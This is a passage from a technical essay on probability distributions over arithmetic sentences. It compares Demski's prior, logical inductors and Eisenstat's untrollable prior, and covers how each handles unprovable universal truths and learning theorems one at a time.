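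A reasoner that gives up convergence therefore becomes at least 99% sure that g will settle on 0, then at least 99% sure that it will settle on 1, infinitely often, and is wrong each time. If it took bets at its own probabilities, someone could buy a one-dollar ticket on D0 whenever the price fell to 2 cents or less and sell it whenever the price reached 99 cents. Each round would earn at least 97 cents, and there is no limit to the number of rounds.

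Averaging the guesses over time smooths their swings but doesn't guarantee that they converge. The averages are also computable and satisfy the same conditions as the original guesses, so we can construct a new g that reacts to the averages, and they won't settle on its sentences.

Montagna, Simi and Sorbi (1996), in *Logic and probabilistic systems*, studied probabilities over arithmetic that change by trial and error, following ideas of the logician Roberto Magari. Some of their functions give every true Σ2 sentence limit probability 1, but none give every true Π2 sentence limit probability 1. They also prove that for every k some true Π3 sentence has a limit probability below 1/2^k. The example of D0 and D1 shows that if one of their functions gives every true Σ2 sentence limit probability 1, it must leave some other sentences without a limit.

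A reasoner could still describe unsettled guesses by their bounds. *Logic and probabilistic systems* formalizes this with two relations between a sentence and a fraction q: the sentence's probability is eventually at most q, or eventually at least q. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, every fraction below 1 is a lower bound on its probability. For D0, no fraction above 0.02 is a lower bound and none below 0.99 is an upper bound, so we learn almost nothing from the bounds.

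### Leaving gaps

In Herreshoff's proposal, a random theory contains only universal sentences, and P(φ) and P(not φ) need not add up to 1. We can read the chance that the theory proves φ as a lower bound on the probability of φ, and 1 minus the chance that it proves "not φ" as an upper bound. These bounds are equal for a coherent distribution, but here they can be as far apart as 0 and 1.

| Kind of sentence | Lower bound | Upper bound |
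|---|---|---|
| true Σ2, including every true universal sentence | 1 | 1 |
| false Π2 | 0 | 0 |
| true Π2 that does not follow from PA and true universal sentences | 0 | 1 |
| negation of such a Π2 sentence | 0 | 1 |

The twin prime conjecture may belong in the third row. If it does, the reasoner can't settle it, even with more computation, because the random theory already contains every true universal sentence.

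These gaps don't restore convergence. We saw that no program converges to Herreshoff's probabilities, and the argument with g shows that the problem is not limited to his proposal. That argument needs only that mutually exclusive sentences have probabilities adding up to at most 1, not that P(φ) and P(not φ) add up to exactly 1.

Intuitionistic probabilities, which Demski suggested, must also be low for some true universal sentences if they converge on every sentence. Intuitionistic logic doesn't assume that every sentence is either true or false, but it still proves that g can't settle on two different numbers, and that if a universal claim about g holds from step N on, then there is such a step. The gaps do avoid false beliefs, since Herreshoff's theory proves nothing false.

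A small change to the proposal makes its probabilities limit-computable. After each draw, the reasoner flips a coin and stops drawing if it lands tails. The random theory is then PA plus finitely many true universal sentences. Very long sequences of draws have negligible probability, so a program can approximate the probabilities by checking the shorter sequences with more and more time. The reasoner still believes nothing false. But the process may stop at the first coin flip, before it has added anything to PA, so every true universal sentence that PA doesn't prove has a probability below 1.

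A reasoner could also keep convergence and full certainty about true universal sentences by dropping the requirement that a sentence be no more probable than what it implies. But this reasoner might be certain that g displays 3 at every step from 5,000 on and still doubt that there is a step after which g always displays 3. Such probabilities would have no clear use.

### More computing power

The remaining option is to allow distributions that no program can approximate. One level above the limit-computable distributions, at Δ3, a program computes guesses f(φ, m, n), and the probability of φ is their limit as n goes to infinity first and then m. Each further level adds another limit.

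At level Δ3, a coherent distribution can give probability 1 to every true universal sentence. Salehi and Seraji show how to build a suitable completion, using Lindenbaum's method with a different starting point. Instead of starting from a theory whose axioms a program can list, they start from one that also contains all true universal sentences. Checking whether the next sentence is consistent with this theory is a Π2 question, so the answers, and the completion, are one level harder to reach. (They start from a weak fragment of PA, but the method works equally well with PA itself.)

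For every n, starting the construction with all true Πn sentences gives a Δ(n + 2) completion that also contains all true Σ(n + 1) sentences. Salehi and Seraji also report Petr Hájek's 1977 theorem, which extends Jeroslow's result to higher levels by showing that a consistent Δn theory containing PA can't contain all true Π(n − 1) sentences. Because we can extract a completion from any coherent distribution without moving up a level, the same limits apply to distributions.

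| Level of the distribution | How we reach its values | Can be certain of every true sentence in | Can't be certain of every true sentence in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ1 | a program computes them to any accuracy | no coherent distribution exists | |
| Δ2 | one limit | Σ1 | Π1 |
| Δ3 | a limit of limits | Π1 and Σ2 | Π2 |
| Δ4 | three nested limits | Π2 and Σ3 | Π3 |
| no level | none | all classes (full Gaifman condition) | |

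Moving to Δ3 also removes the problem that Sawin and Demski found. For each sentence consistent with PA and the true universal sentences, we can build a completion that contains it, then mix these completions with positive weights that add up to 1. The mixture is still Δ3, and it gives probability 1 to every true universal sentence and positive probability to every true sentence of arithmetic, including every true Π2 sentence.

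However, a Δ3 distribution is much harder to approximate than a limit-computable one. A reasoner with a limit-computable prior can run a program and know that its guesses will eventually be close to the right value, even without knowing when. A Δ3 distribution is a limit of limits, which gives no such assurance. For a fixed m, the guesses f(φ, m, n) may approach a value far from P(φ). If the reasoner instead increases m and n together, the guesses may never settle, as happened with D0 and D1.

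For any one class of sentences, a distribution at some finite level can satisfy the Gaifman condition restricted to that class. The full condition requires all these restricted versions at once, so no distribution at any level in the table satisfies it.

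## What particular priors believe about unprovable universal truths

A coherent distribution that a program can approach must give some true universal sentences a low probability, but the general argument does not give a familiar example. A prior can give probability 1 to the consistency of PA, for instance, if we add that sentence to the axioms before building the prior. The best-known constructions, when they start from PA alone, give a probability below 1 to every universal truth that PA cannot prove, including the consistency of PA.

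### Drawing sentences at random

Demski's prior is the simplest case. This is the procedure as Hahn restates it in notes from a workshop on logical priors, with PA as the starting theory:

1. Draw a sentence at random, with probability proportional to 2^-length.
2. Add it to the theory, unless it contradicts the theory or already follows from it.
3. Go back to step 1.

Suppose we encode each sentence as a bit string, with no string a prefix of another. The weights 2^-length then add up to at most 1, so each draw produces a given sentence with probability at least 2^-length. With probability 1, every sentence is eventually drawn, and from then on the theory either implies or contradicts it. The result is a completion of PA, and the prior probability of φ is the probability that this completion contains φ.

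We can think of this as a race between φ and its negation. To keep the numbers small, suppose the only sentences in the language are C ("PA is consistent"), C2 ("PA together with C is consistent") and their negations. C2 implies C, as before.

| First sentence drawn | Chance | Chance that C is then in the completion | Chance that C2 is then in the completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.4 | 1 | 3/4 |
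| C2 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| not C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| not C2 | 0.1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Overall | 1 | 0.767 | 0.6 |

If C comes first, for example, the next sentence to matter is either C2 or "not C2". C2 is three times as likely, so it is accepted in 3/4 of these runs. C ends up with probability 0.767, well above its 0.4 chance of being drawn first, because C2 implies C. The false sentence "not C" ends up with probability 0.233.

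The race is more complicated with infinitely many sentences, but the ceiling described earlier for Goldbach's conjecture applies to every true universal sentence φ that PA does not prove. If "φ has a counterexample" has a 20-bit code, the probability of φ cannot exceed 1 − 2^-20, however many instances of φ we check.

The actual probability can be much lower than this upper bound. If φ and its negation were the only sentences that mattered, and the negation sign added one bit, φ would be drawn before its negation with probability 2/3, whatever its length. In the full language, the probability depends on every sentence that implies φ or its negation, and therefore on how we code sentences as bits. The probability that Demski's prior gives to the consistency of PA depends mostly on this coding.

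The ceiling also holds for questions that PA does not settle instance by instance, such as whether a new predicate E holds of every number. Let H be the sentence "PA is inconsistent, and E holds of exactly those numbers that do not code a proof of 0 = 1". H is consistent with PA, and together they imply E(0), E(1), E(2) and so on, but also that E fails somewhere. If the code of H has 60 bits, then after any number of positive instances the probability that E fails somewhere is still at least 2^-60. Demski's prior thus gives positive weight to a hidden exception of the kind described earlier, though no one put it there on purpose.

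Every sentence that PA does not refute also has a probability of at least 2^-length, where length is the number of bits in the sentence's code. This includes every true Π2 sentence, so a true universal sentence with a probability below 2^-20 must have a code longer than 20 bits.

### Drawing programs instead

Garrabrant and colleagues modify the procedure by drawing programs at random. They feed an infinite string of coin tosses to a universal computer, one that can run any program, and read its output as a finite or infinite list of sentences. If the whole list is consistent with the theory so far, they add all of it. Otherwise they add none of it. With probability 1 the result is again a completion.

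*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* describes Eisenstat's prior as a modification of Demski's, and says the main advance is that certain infinite sets of sentences get positive probability. PA is a good example if we start from logic alone. It has infinitely many axioms, and no consistent finite set of sentences in its language implies them all. But a short program can print them, and if that program is drawn first, the theory gains all of PA at once.

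The gain is smaller for universal sentences. Suppose a program prints an infinite list of true universal sentences. Arithmetic can define truth for this class, so "every universal sentence that this program prints is true" is itself a universal sentence. Together with PA, it implies everything on the list, so drawing that one sentence would have been enough.

The ceiling on φ's probability also remains. If a 20-bit program prints only "φ has a counterexample", that program comes first with probability at least 2^-20. The estimates behave differently before the limit, however, because the modified prior is inductively coherent. The full definition of inductive coherence has three conditions. A sequence is called quickly computable if a program prints its nth sentence in time polynomial in n.

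1. The stage-n estimate for a contradiction tends to 0.
2. If a sequence is quickly computable and PA proves that each sentence implies the next, the stage-n estimates for the nth sentences converge.
3. If three sequences are quickly computable and PA proves, for each n, that exactly one of the three nth sentences is true, then their stage-n estimates have a sum that tends to 1.

Conditions 2 and 3 also apply to constant sequences, because a program that prints the same sentence forever is fast. By condition 2, the estimates for any single sentence therefore converge, and by condition 3, the limits add up as coherence requires. The early confidence in theorems described before also follows from condition 3, if we put theorems in the first sequence and contradictions in the other two.

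The modified prior meets these conditions because nothing can permanently block a program that prints only theorems. At stage n the approximation draws 2^n strings and runs the computer on each for 2^n steps. If the theorem-printing program has a 20-bit code, the chance that none of the strings begins with this code is 37% at stage 20 and about 10^-14 at stage 25. An earlier list that contradicts PA can still exclude the theorems at first, but the longer search at later stages finds the contradiction.

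An unprovable truth φ has no such protection. If there are 20-bit programs that print φ and its negation, the approximation has almost certainly drawn both by stage 25. Whichever it draws first excludes the other. φ and its negation are each consistent with PA, so further searching will never overturn the result.

The instances of φ behave differently from φ itself. If φ is "for all n, R(n)", a fast program can print R(1), R(2), R(3) and so on, and all of them are theorems. So the stage-n estimate for R(n) tends to 1, even if checking R(n) takes far longer than n steps.

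Inductive coherence alone does not keep the probability of φ below 1. An approximation that meets the three conditions for the larger theory "PA plus C" gives C probability 1. It also meets the conditions for PA, since every theorem of PA is a theorem of the larger theory. The uncertainty about C comes from sampling over everything that PA leaves undecided.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of forum posts, introduced the idea under the name uniform coherence and credits the proof for the modified prior mainly to Benja Fallenstein. A revised definition in the same series drops the requirement that sequences be quickly computable. It covers patterns of every form and allows more time for those that take longer to express.

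### Prices that no trader can exploit

*Logical Induction* replaces the random draws with a market. On each day n, a program sets a price between 0 and 1 dollar for a share in each sentence. The share pays a dollar if the sentence is true, and its price is the reasoner's probability for that sentence. A separate process publishes more and more theorems of PA. A trader is a program that, in time polynomial in n, chooses how many shares to buy and sell on day n, given the prices up to that day. Each day, we value the trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes the theorems published so far true. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all such assignments, are bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader exploits.

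A trader's orders must also vary continuously with the prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader switched abruptly from buying at 49 cents to selling at 50, no price would be stable, but if their orders change gradually, there is some price in between at which they neither buy nor sell. *Logical Induction* uses this continuity to construct a computable logical inductor for any process that publishes theorems.

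Three of its theorems matter most here:

- Limit coherence: the price of every sentence converges, and the limits form a coherent distribution.
- Provability induction: if a sequence of theorems is quickly computable, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1. For a quickly computable sequence of sentences that PA refutes, it tends to 0.
- Non-dogmatism: if PA does not prove φ, the limiting price of φ is below 1. If PA does not refute φ, the limiting price is above 0.

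Suppose a very slow program q eventually prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input n, but PA cannot prove that q never prints anything else. By provability induction, a logical inductor's probability for "q prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n" is close to 1 by day n for large enough n, even though running q on n might take until day 2^n. By non-dogmatism, its probability for the universal sentence "q never prints anything else" converges to a limit below 1.

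The proof of non-dogmatism uses a trader with one dollar. Applied to a true universal φ that PA cannot prove, it works like this:

| When the price of "not φ" falls below | The trader spends at most | Total spent | Shares held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $0.50 | $0.50 | 1 |
| 1/4 | $0.25 | $0.75 | 2 |
| 1/8 | $0.125 | $0.875 | 3 |
| 1/1,024 | $0.00098 | $0.999 | 10 |

If the price of "not φ" tended to 0, the trader would end up with an unlimited number of shares for less than a dollar in total. PA never refutes "not φ", so there is always an admissible assignment in which every share is worth a dollar. The trader would therefore exploit the market, which is impossible, so the price of "not φ" must stay above some positive number.

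This trader is betting on a falsehood. Since φ is true, the shares never pay, and anyone who followed the strategy would lose their dollar. The trader counts as exploiting the market only because the definition includes the shares' value under assignments that are wrong about the ordinary numbers. No program can tell which assignment is the true one, and valuing the shares differently, so that such bets are not rewarded, could not have produced a market that converges, is coherent in the limit and becomes certain of every true universal sentence. It could at most produce certainty about some of them, which we can also get by adding those sentences to PA at the start.

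*Logical Induction* also bounds how close a limiting price can be to 0 or 1. Let κ(φ) be the length of the shortest program that prints φ, on a computer for which no program is the beginning of another. There is a positive constant c such that the limiting price of φ is at least c × 2^-κ(φ) if PA does not refute φ, and at most 1 − c × 2^-κ(φ) if PA does not prove it. The floor and ceiling in Demski's prior have the same form. Because c depends on the market and the theorem gives no value for it, the bound gives no usable figure for a sentence such as C.

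### What giving up Π1 certainty buys

*Logical Induction* lists seventeen properties one might want in a reasoner and proves versions of the first twelve for its market. It notes that the thirteenth, Π1 certainty, conflicts with computable approximation and coherence in the limit, and cites Sawin and Demski for a further conflict with non-dogmatism. The market lacks Π1 certainty, but because it is non-dogmatic and PA refutes no true sentence, it gives no true Π2 sentence probability 0.

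The sentence Z shows how the exchange works. Recall that Z is true if and only if, for every k, the reasoner's guess for Z falls below 1/k at some stage from k on. For reasoners with Π1 certainty, Z was true and its guesses came arbitrarily close to 0 again and again. Now let the guesses be the prices of a logical inductor:

1. Suppose PA refuted Z. Its price would tend to 0 by coherence, which would make Z true. But PA refutes only false sentences, so it does not refute Z.
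2. By non-dogmatism, the price of Z therefore has a positive limit, say 0.04.
3. From some day on, the price stays above 0.03. It then never falls below 1/k for any k of 34 or more, so Z is false.
4. For a large enough number K, "on every day from K on, the price of Z is at least 1/K" is a true universal sentence. It implies "not Z", whose limiting price is 0.96, so its own limiting price is at most 0.96.

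So the market gives a small positive probability to a false Π2 sentence and a probability below 1 to a true universal sentence about its own prices. The argument only needs a coherent limit that gives positive probability to every sentence PA does not refute, so it also applies to both versions of Demski's prior.

We also learn less from a positive limiting probability than we did under Π1 certainty, where it implied that a Π2 sentence was true. If a logical inductor's probability for the twin prime conjecture converges to 0.37, it follows only that PA neither proves nor refutes the conjecture. The limiting probabilities of true Π2 sentences also have no common positive lower bound, because adding an idle quantifier turns a universal sentence into a Π2 sentence, and we already know that some true universal sentences have limiting probabilities as low as we like.

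### Trust in PA, up to any finite length

*Logical Induction* proves several theorems about consistency. One is that, for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction from PA has f(n) symbols or fewer" tends to 1 as n grows. With f(n) = 2^(2^n), the sentence for day 10 covers proofs of up to 2^1,024 symbols, a number with 309 digits. The theorem does not give a day by which the prices are high.

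This follows from provability induction. Each of these sentences can be proved in PA by checking the finitely many candidate proofs one by one. The sentences are also short, since each needs only a description of f and the number n. The same holds for any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. For example, if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent, a logical inductor for PA also approaches certainty that ZFC has no contradiction of length f(n) or less.

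*Logical Induction* points out that a much cruder method, assuming every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction, would also satisfy these theorems. But this method would keep accepting an inconsistent theory while its shortest contradiction was too long to find. A logical inductor does better in some cases. If a fast program prints descriptions of inconsistent theories, the price of "the nth theory is inconsistent" on day n tends to 1, even when the contradictions are very long.

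The price of C, "PA is consistent", converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the limit is 0.9. For every fixed length, the limiting price of "PA has a contradiction of at most this length" is 0, so the remaining 0.1 belongs entirely to completions in which the proof of a contradiction has an infinite code.

Similarly, if a program runs forever but PA cannot prove this, the limiting price of "it halts" is positive. But for every computable f, the price on day n of "it halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0 as n grows. In the limit, the error therefore affects only the question of whether the program ever halts, not whether it halts within a stated time.

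### The constructions side by side

The table compares the constructions with the all-or-nothing program, which has Π1 certainty but does not converge. The last column describes the estimates before the limit.

| Construction | Coherent in the limit | True universal sentence that PA does not prove | True Π2 sentence that PA does not prove | Estimates at stage n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demski's prior | yes | strictly between 0 and 1 | strictly between 0 and 1 | no guarantee from coherence in the limit |
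| Version that draws programs | yes | strictly between 0 and 1 | strictly between 0 and 1 | near 1 for the nth theorem of a quickly computable sequence |
| Logical inductor | yes | strictly between 0 and 1 | strictly between 0 and 1 | the same, and about 1/10 for "the nth digit of π is a 7", if the digits are hard to predict |
| All-or-nothing program | no, some guesses never settle | 1 | can come arbitrarily close to 0 again and again | no guarantee |

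The prior of Hutter and colleagues, which gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1, is not in the table because no program can approach it.

Demski's original prior and a logical inductor have the same entries for universal and Π2 sentences. A logical inductor is preferable for its estimates at finite stages, but it has no advantage in which universal truths a reasoner can become certain of.

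All three coherent constructions give each true universal sentence positive probability, but they give probability 0 to the event that all true universal sentences hold. Suppose one of the constructions gave this event positive probability. By the theorem of measure theory that we used for computable distributions, conditioning on some finite set of sentences would raise that probability above 0.99. The conditioned distribution would still be coherent, a program could still approach it, and it would give every true universal sentence a probability above 0.99. But we know that every such distribution gives some true universal sentence a probability of at most 0.01.

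*Logical Induction* proves that if a program lists sentences that are jointly consistent with PA, the limiting price of the conjunction of any finite number of them stays above a fixed positive number. The theorem does not cover the true universal sentences, because no program can list them. A completion drawn at random from any of the three distributions therefore contains, with probability 1, a false sentence of the form "program p halts".

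## Learning theorems one at a time

Demski's approximation and the prices of a logical inductor both change as more proofs are found, but these changes do not follow Bayes' rule. A more orthodox reasoner would start with a computable prior, prove theorems one by one, and condition on each. A computable prior cannot be coherent with PA, but it can obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and the reasoner may hope that conditioning on theorems will supply the rest of coherence.

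The forum post *The Two-Update Problem, Part 2* considers the simplest version, in which every sentence starts with probability 1/2, independently of all the others. Let x be the twin prime conjecture and let y be "there is a twin pair above 10". The four combinations of truth values are equally likely at first. When the reasoner proves that x implies y, it rules out the combination in which x is true and y is false. Only one of the remaining three has x true, so the probability of x falls to 1/3.

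The conjecture also implies that there is a twin pair above 100, above 1,000 and so on, and each of these implications halves the odds on x again. Implications in the other direction double the odds. For example, x follows from "for every N above 3, a twin pair lies between N and 2^N", and from the versions with 3^N and 4^N. None of these trivial theorems is evidence about twin primes, yet the reasoner ends up nearly certain of the conjecture or of its negation, depending on which implications the proof search reaches first.

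### Halving the odds with a true theorem

Demski (2016) shows in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that no computable prior avoids the problem, even one that treats these claims about twin primes as connected. He credits the following argument mainly to Scott Garrabrant. Let P be the reasoner's prior and x any sentence to which P assigns a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

1. Suppose every theorem y of PA had P(y given x) of at least 0.6. Every sentence that PA refutes would then have at most 0.4. A program could calculate these probabilities to within 0.05 and answer "yes" when the estimate is above 0.5. It would answer "yes" to all theorems and "no" to all refutable sentences, and we know from the sentence D that no program H can do this. So some theorem y1 has P(y1 given x) below 0.6.
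2. The same argument works after conditioning on x and y1, so some theorem y2 has a probability below 0.6 given both. Let y be "y1 and y2". This is also a theorem, and P(y given x) is below 0.36. (If x and y1 together have probability 0, y1 is enough on its own.)
3. Now tell the reasoner that x implies y. This is a theorem because y is one. If x is false, the implication holds automatically, so the cases in which x is false all survive. Of the cases in which x is true, more than half drop out, because y is false in them. So the odds on x fall by more than half.

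Step 3 can be repeated on the updated beliefs, with a new theorem y each time. Lowering the probability of "not x" in the same way raises the probability of x. The table starts from even odds and assumes that each theorem changes the odds by a factor of exactly 2.

| Theorems the reasoner has learned | Odds on x | Probability of x |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 : 1 | 0.5 |
| one of the form "x implies y" | 1 : 2 | 0.333 |
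| ten of the form "x implies y" | 1 : 1,024 | 1/1,025, about 0.001 |
| those ten, then twenty of the form "not x implies y" | 1,024 : 1 | 1,024/1,025, about 0.999 |

Someone who chooses the order of the theorems can find each y by going through the theorems of PA and calculating P(y given x) until they reach one for which it is low enough. They never tell the reasoner anything false. Demski calls a reasoner that can be manipulated this way "trollable", and compares this to people's reactions to the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original, and learning this may reasonably lower someone's confidence in the axiom.

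The proof needs three conditions on the prior:

- It is computable. A coherent distribution gives every theorem probability 1 from the start, so there would be nothing to learn.
- It is propositionally coherent, meaning that it respects "and", "or" and "not". Step 3 relies on this when it treats "x and (x implies y)" as the same claim as "x and y".
- It gives no theorem probability 0, since otherwise some updates would be undefined.

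If the prior also gives positive probability to every sentence that PA does not refute, no theorem can move the probability of an undecidable x to 0 or 1, and the swings can go on forever. The probability of a sentence that PA decides can also swing until the reasoner learns its proof or refutation. If the theorems come in an unlucky order, the reasoner can become almost certain of a sentence and later learn that PA refutes it.

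### One list that works against every prior

In *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, also from 2016, Demski sketches a proof that one fixed list of theorems is enough, so the person choosing them doesn't have to study the reasoner. The reasoner learns "x implies t0", "x implies t1" and so on, where t0, t1, ... are all the theorems of PA in the order some program prints them.

The cases where x is false always remain, but the cases where x is true shrink to those where t0, t1, t2 and all the other theorems are also true. These are the completions of PA that contain x, and we saw earlier that a computable distribution gives the completions of PA a total probability of 0. So the probability of x tends to 0 for any x and any computable prior.

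The reasoner may also learn the theorems t0, t1, t2 themselves. Learning tn cancels the effect of learning "x implies tn", apart from any evidence tn gives about x. But if the reasoner learns the implications far enough ahead of the theorems t0, t1, t2, the probability of an undecidable x still tends to 0. The probability tends to 1 if the reasoner learns the same theorems in a different order, with the implications from "not x" far enough ahead. It eventually learns every theorem of PA in both cases, so the limits differ only because of the order.

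This does not contradict Gaifman and Snir's convergence theorem, which allows exceptions with total probability 0 under the reasoner's own prior. For a computable prior, the worlds in which all of PA's theorems are true can all be exceptions.

Even a clever reasoner cannot keep the probability of x from falling to 0 by learning to predict the announcements. An announcement that the reasoner already expects hardly changes their beliefs, so the probability of x would stop falling at some positive value if they came to expect the list quickly enough. But each announcement multiplies the odds on x by the probability that the reasoner gave it on the assumption that x is true. The product of all these factors is the probability of all of PA's theorems given x, which is 0. So the reasoner never learns to expect the list fast enough, even if a simple, fast program produces it and the reasoner has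 far more computing power.

If a reasoner finds every theorem before anyone else can announce it, other people cannot mislead them. However, the reasoner then depends on the order of their own proof search, and Demski's main concern was that this order could mislead them just as badly.

### Learning that a sentence is provable

In *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, Demski had designed a prior for a reasoner that conditions on "PA proves φ" instead of φ itself. The prior assumes that whatever PA proves is true, so φ becomes certain as well. The advantage is that a proof from someone else's computer counts as much as one from the reasoner's own theorem prover, provided the reasoner knows that both use the axioms of PA. The prior is computable because its rules about provability form the logic GLS, in which a program can check every inference.

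The order still matters, as *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows. Let Q be the sentence "PA does not refute x". The separation argument, with small changes, yields a theorem y such that the reasoner, assuming Q, gives "PA does not refute y" a probability of at most 1/2. The reasoner then learns that PA proves "x implies y". This rules out none of the cases in which Q is false, because PA then refutes x and so proves that x implies anything. Among the cases in which Q is true, it rules out those in which PA refutes y, because PA would then refute x too. The odds on Q therefore fall by at least half.

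The reasoner believes that x implies Q, since PA refutes only false sentences. The probability of x is therefore at most that of Q, and it falls towards 0 as the process continues. The same steps with "not x" raise the probability of x, as long as the reasoner thinks that PA might prove x. Demski shows that the probabilities of some sentences can always be pushed either up or down, and that extra theorems can keep them swinging between values near 0 and values near 1.

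### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found a solution, which Demski wrote up in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). It draws sentences at random with fixed positive weights that add up to 1, as Demski's old procedure did, but rejects a sentence only if truth tables show that it contradicts the earlier ones. The prior is computable because a program can check for such contradictions and calculate a number of draws by which a given sentence or its negation will almost certainly have come up.

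Eisenstat treated the random sequence as the sequence of announcements. When the reasoner learns that x implies y, they condition on the event that the next sentence in the sequence is "x implies y", not merely on its being true. Since each draw depends only on which sentences came before, the reasoner can accept the announced sentences and resume the random drawing from there. The new probability of x is the chance that this continuation settles on x.

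Suppose x, y1, y2, y3 and so on are unrelated sentences, they and their negations all have the same weight, and the implications between them have negligible weight. If the reasoner has learned that x implies y1, the next draw that matters is x, "not x", y1 or "not y1", each with probability 1/4. Drawing x makes x true, drawing "not x" or "not y1" makes x false, and drawing y1 leaves the probability of x at 1/2. The probability of x is therefore 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, while ordinary conditioning gives 1/3. After k such implications, the probability is (1 − 2^-(k+1)) / (k + 1), while ordinary conditioning gives 1 / (1 + 2^k).

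| Implications learned | Ordinary conditioning | Eisenstat's update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.292 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.164 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.091 |

The probability of x falls more slowly under Eisenstat's prior because the next sentence is unlikely to be exactly "x implies y1" whether x is true or false, so both cases lose most of their weight. Ordinary conditioning on "x implies y1" takes no weight from the cases in which x is false.

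The last column would still tend to 0 if the equal weights continued forever, but infinitely many sentences cannot have equal weights that add up to 1. However many implications the reasoner has learned, x might be the next sentence drawn, so its probability never falls below its weight until the announcements settle it. Likewise, it never rises above 1 minus the weight of "not x". If x and "not x" both have weight 0.01, for example, the probability of x stays between 0.01 and 0.99.

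### Why the beliefs converge, and to what

The probability of x could stay between its lower and upper bounds and still oscillate forever, so convergence needs a further proof, which again uses the weights. Suppose that x and "not x" together have weight 0.02, and choose a finite set F of sentences so large that the sentences outside it have total weight 0.0002. Until x is settled, a draw is a hundred times as likely to produce x or its negation as a sentence outside F. The process therefore settles x before drawing any sentence outside F in more than 99% of cases, and announcements that only concern sentences outside F can change the probability of x by no more than about 1%.

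The probability of x depends, up to a small margin, only on which combinations of truth values for the sentences in F are still possible. There are finitely many combinations, and announcements can only remove them, so after some point no more are removed and the probability of x stays nearly constant. A larger F gives a smaller margin, so the probability converges. The combinations that remain in the end depend only on which sentences the reasoner learns, not on their order, so the limit doesn't depend on the order either.

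If the announcements are exactly the theorems of PA, the limit is Demski's prior with the same weights and PA as the starting theory, so it is coherent with PA. The two match because a sentence contradicts PA exactly when truth tables show that it contradicts some of PA's theorems. Eisenstat's reasoner and Demski's program therefore approach the same distribution, the first by Bayesian updating and the second by searching for contradictions.

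The reasoner's probabilities converge to a single distribution, but not to the truth. Because that distribution is Demski's prior, every true universal sentence that PA doesn't prove ends up with a probability below 1, and some end up arbitrarily close to 0. The reasoner would become certain of all of them only if someone announced them too, and no program can list them.

A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's drawn version of the result, objected that the protection is weak for most sentences. At most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more. For all the others, the floor is below 0.01, and someone who chooses the order may be able to drive their probabilities very low and then back up. The objection is correct, although the proof of convergence shows that each sentence's probability can make only finitely many swings of any given size. It matters most to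 a reasoner who wants to use the probabilities before they settle.

### Learning patterns as well as sentences

Eisenstat's prior is also poor at learning patterns. The reasoner always expects the next announcement to be a fresh draw with the original weights. After learning R(0) through R(999), they still don't expect R(1,000) unless other announced sentences connect it with the earlier ones.

*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* proposes a remedy that draws programs at random as well as sentences. Each program reads a list of sentences and accepts or rejects it within a time limit, so it works as a rule about which lists are possible, such as "never contradict the output of program t". The procedure then draws a sentence φ and chooses φ or "not φ", with probability proportional to the weight of the surviving rules on each side. It discards the rules on the side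 not chosen, along with any that run out of time, reject the sentences so far, or reject both φ and "not φ". As theorems arrive, this should remove false rules while true ones keep their weight, so the reasoner would learn to trust a reliable program without having to give positive probability to its whole infinite output.

There is a proof that Eisenstat's original prior converges, but the post offers none for this more ambitious version, and its author later found a difficulty. For example, every true list obeys the rule that a list may not contain all four of a, b, "a and b imply not φ", and φ. But a list drawn under this rule may reach a point where the rule forbids both φ and "not φ", and the procedure then discards the rule. The reasoner would therefore expect a rule that has always held to fail eventually. The author suggests counting only those runs in which φ or "not φ" comes up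 before the drawing gets stuck.

### Garrabrant's result on conditional probability

The trouble with ordinary conditioning isn't limited to computable priors. Garrabrant (2015), in *No Good Logical Conditional Probability*, considers a function P(s given T) that takes any consistent set of sentences T, finite or infinite, and returns a probability for s. He asks for three things:

1. Given T, the probabilities are coherent with T.
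2. P(s and r given T) = P(r given T) × P(s given T and r), the usual product rule.
3. If s implies every sentence in T, then adding T to the evidence never makes s less probable.

He proves that every such function is certain of something that the evidence doesn't prove. Take a sentence s that logic alone neither proves nor refutes. Choose a sentence r that s and the evidence so far leave undecided. Given s, either r or "not r" has a probability of at most 1/2. If r does, add "s implies r" to the evidence. Otherwise, add "s implies not r". By the product rule, the odds on s fall by at least half. Repeat this forever, and let T be the set of implications added.

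"Not s" implies every sentence in T, so by condition 3 its probability given all of T is at least as high as at any finite stage. That probability must therefore be 1, unless s had probability 0 or 1 at the start. But T does not refute s, because each r was still open when Garrabrant's construction chose between it and its negation.

The implications in T are not theorems, unlike those in Demski's argument, and P need not be computable. The theorem excludes only functions that accept every consistent T as evidence. János Kramár, commenting on the post, thought this requirement too strong, since a program may be unable to list the sentences in T. A reasoner who learns only from sources that a program could simulate might never encounter such evidence. Garrabrant also left open whether condition 3 is necessary. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, derived condition 3 from the other two when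 T is finite, but the theorem's proof needs it when T is infinite.

Eisenstat's prior shows that one can give up the product rule. After all the sentences in T have been announced, its limit is coherent with T, and it never makes a sentence certain unless T proves it. In the example with one implication, "x and (x implies y1)" has probability 1/4 and "x implies y1" has probability 3/4, so the product rule would give x probability 1/3 after the reasoner learns the implication. The reasoner instead gives x probability 3/8, because learning a sentence from an announcement differs from supposing that it is true.

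### Agreement with one's earlier self

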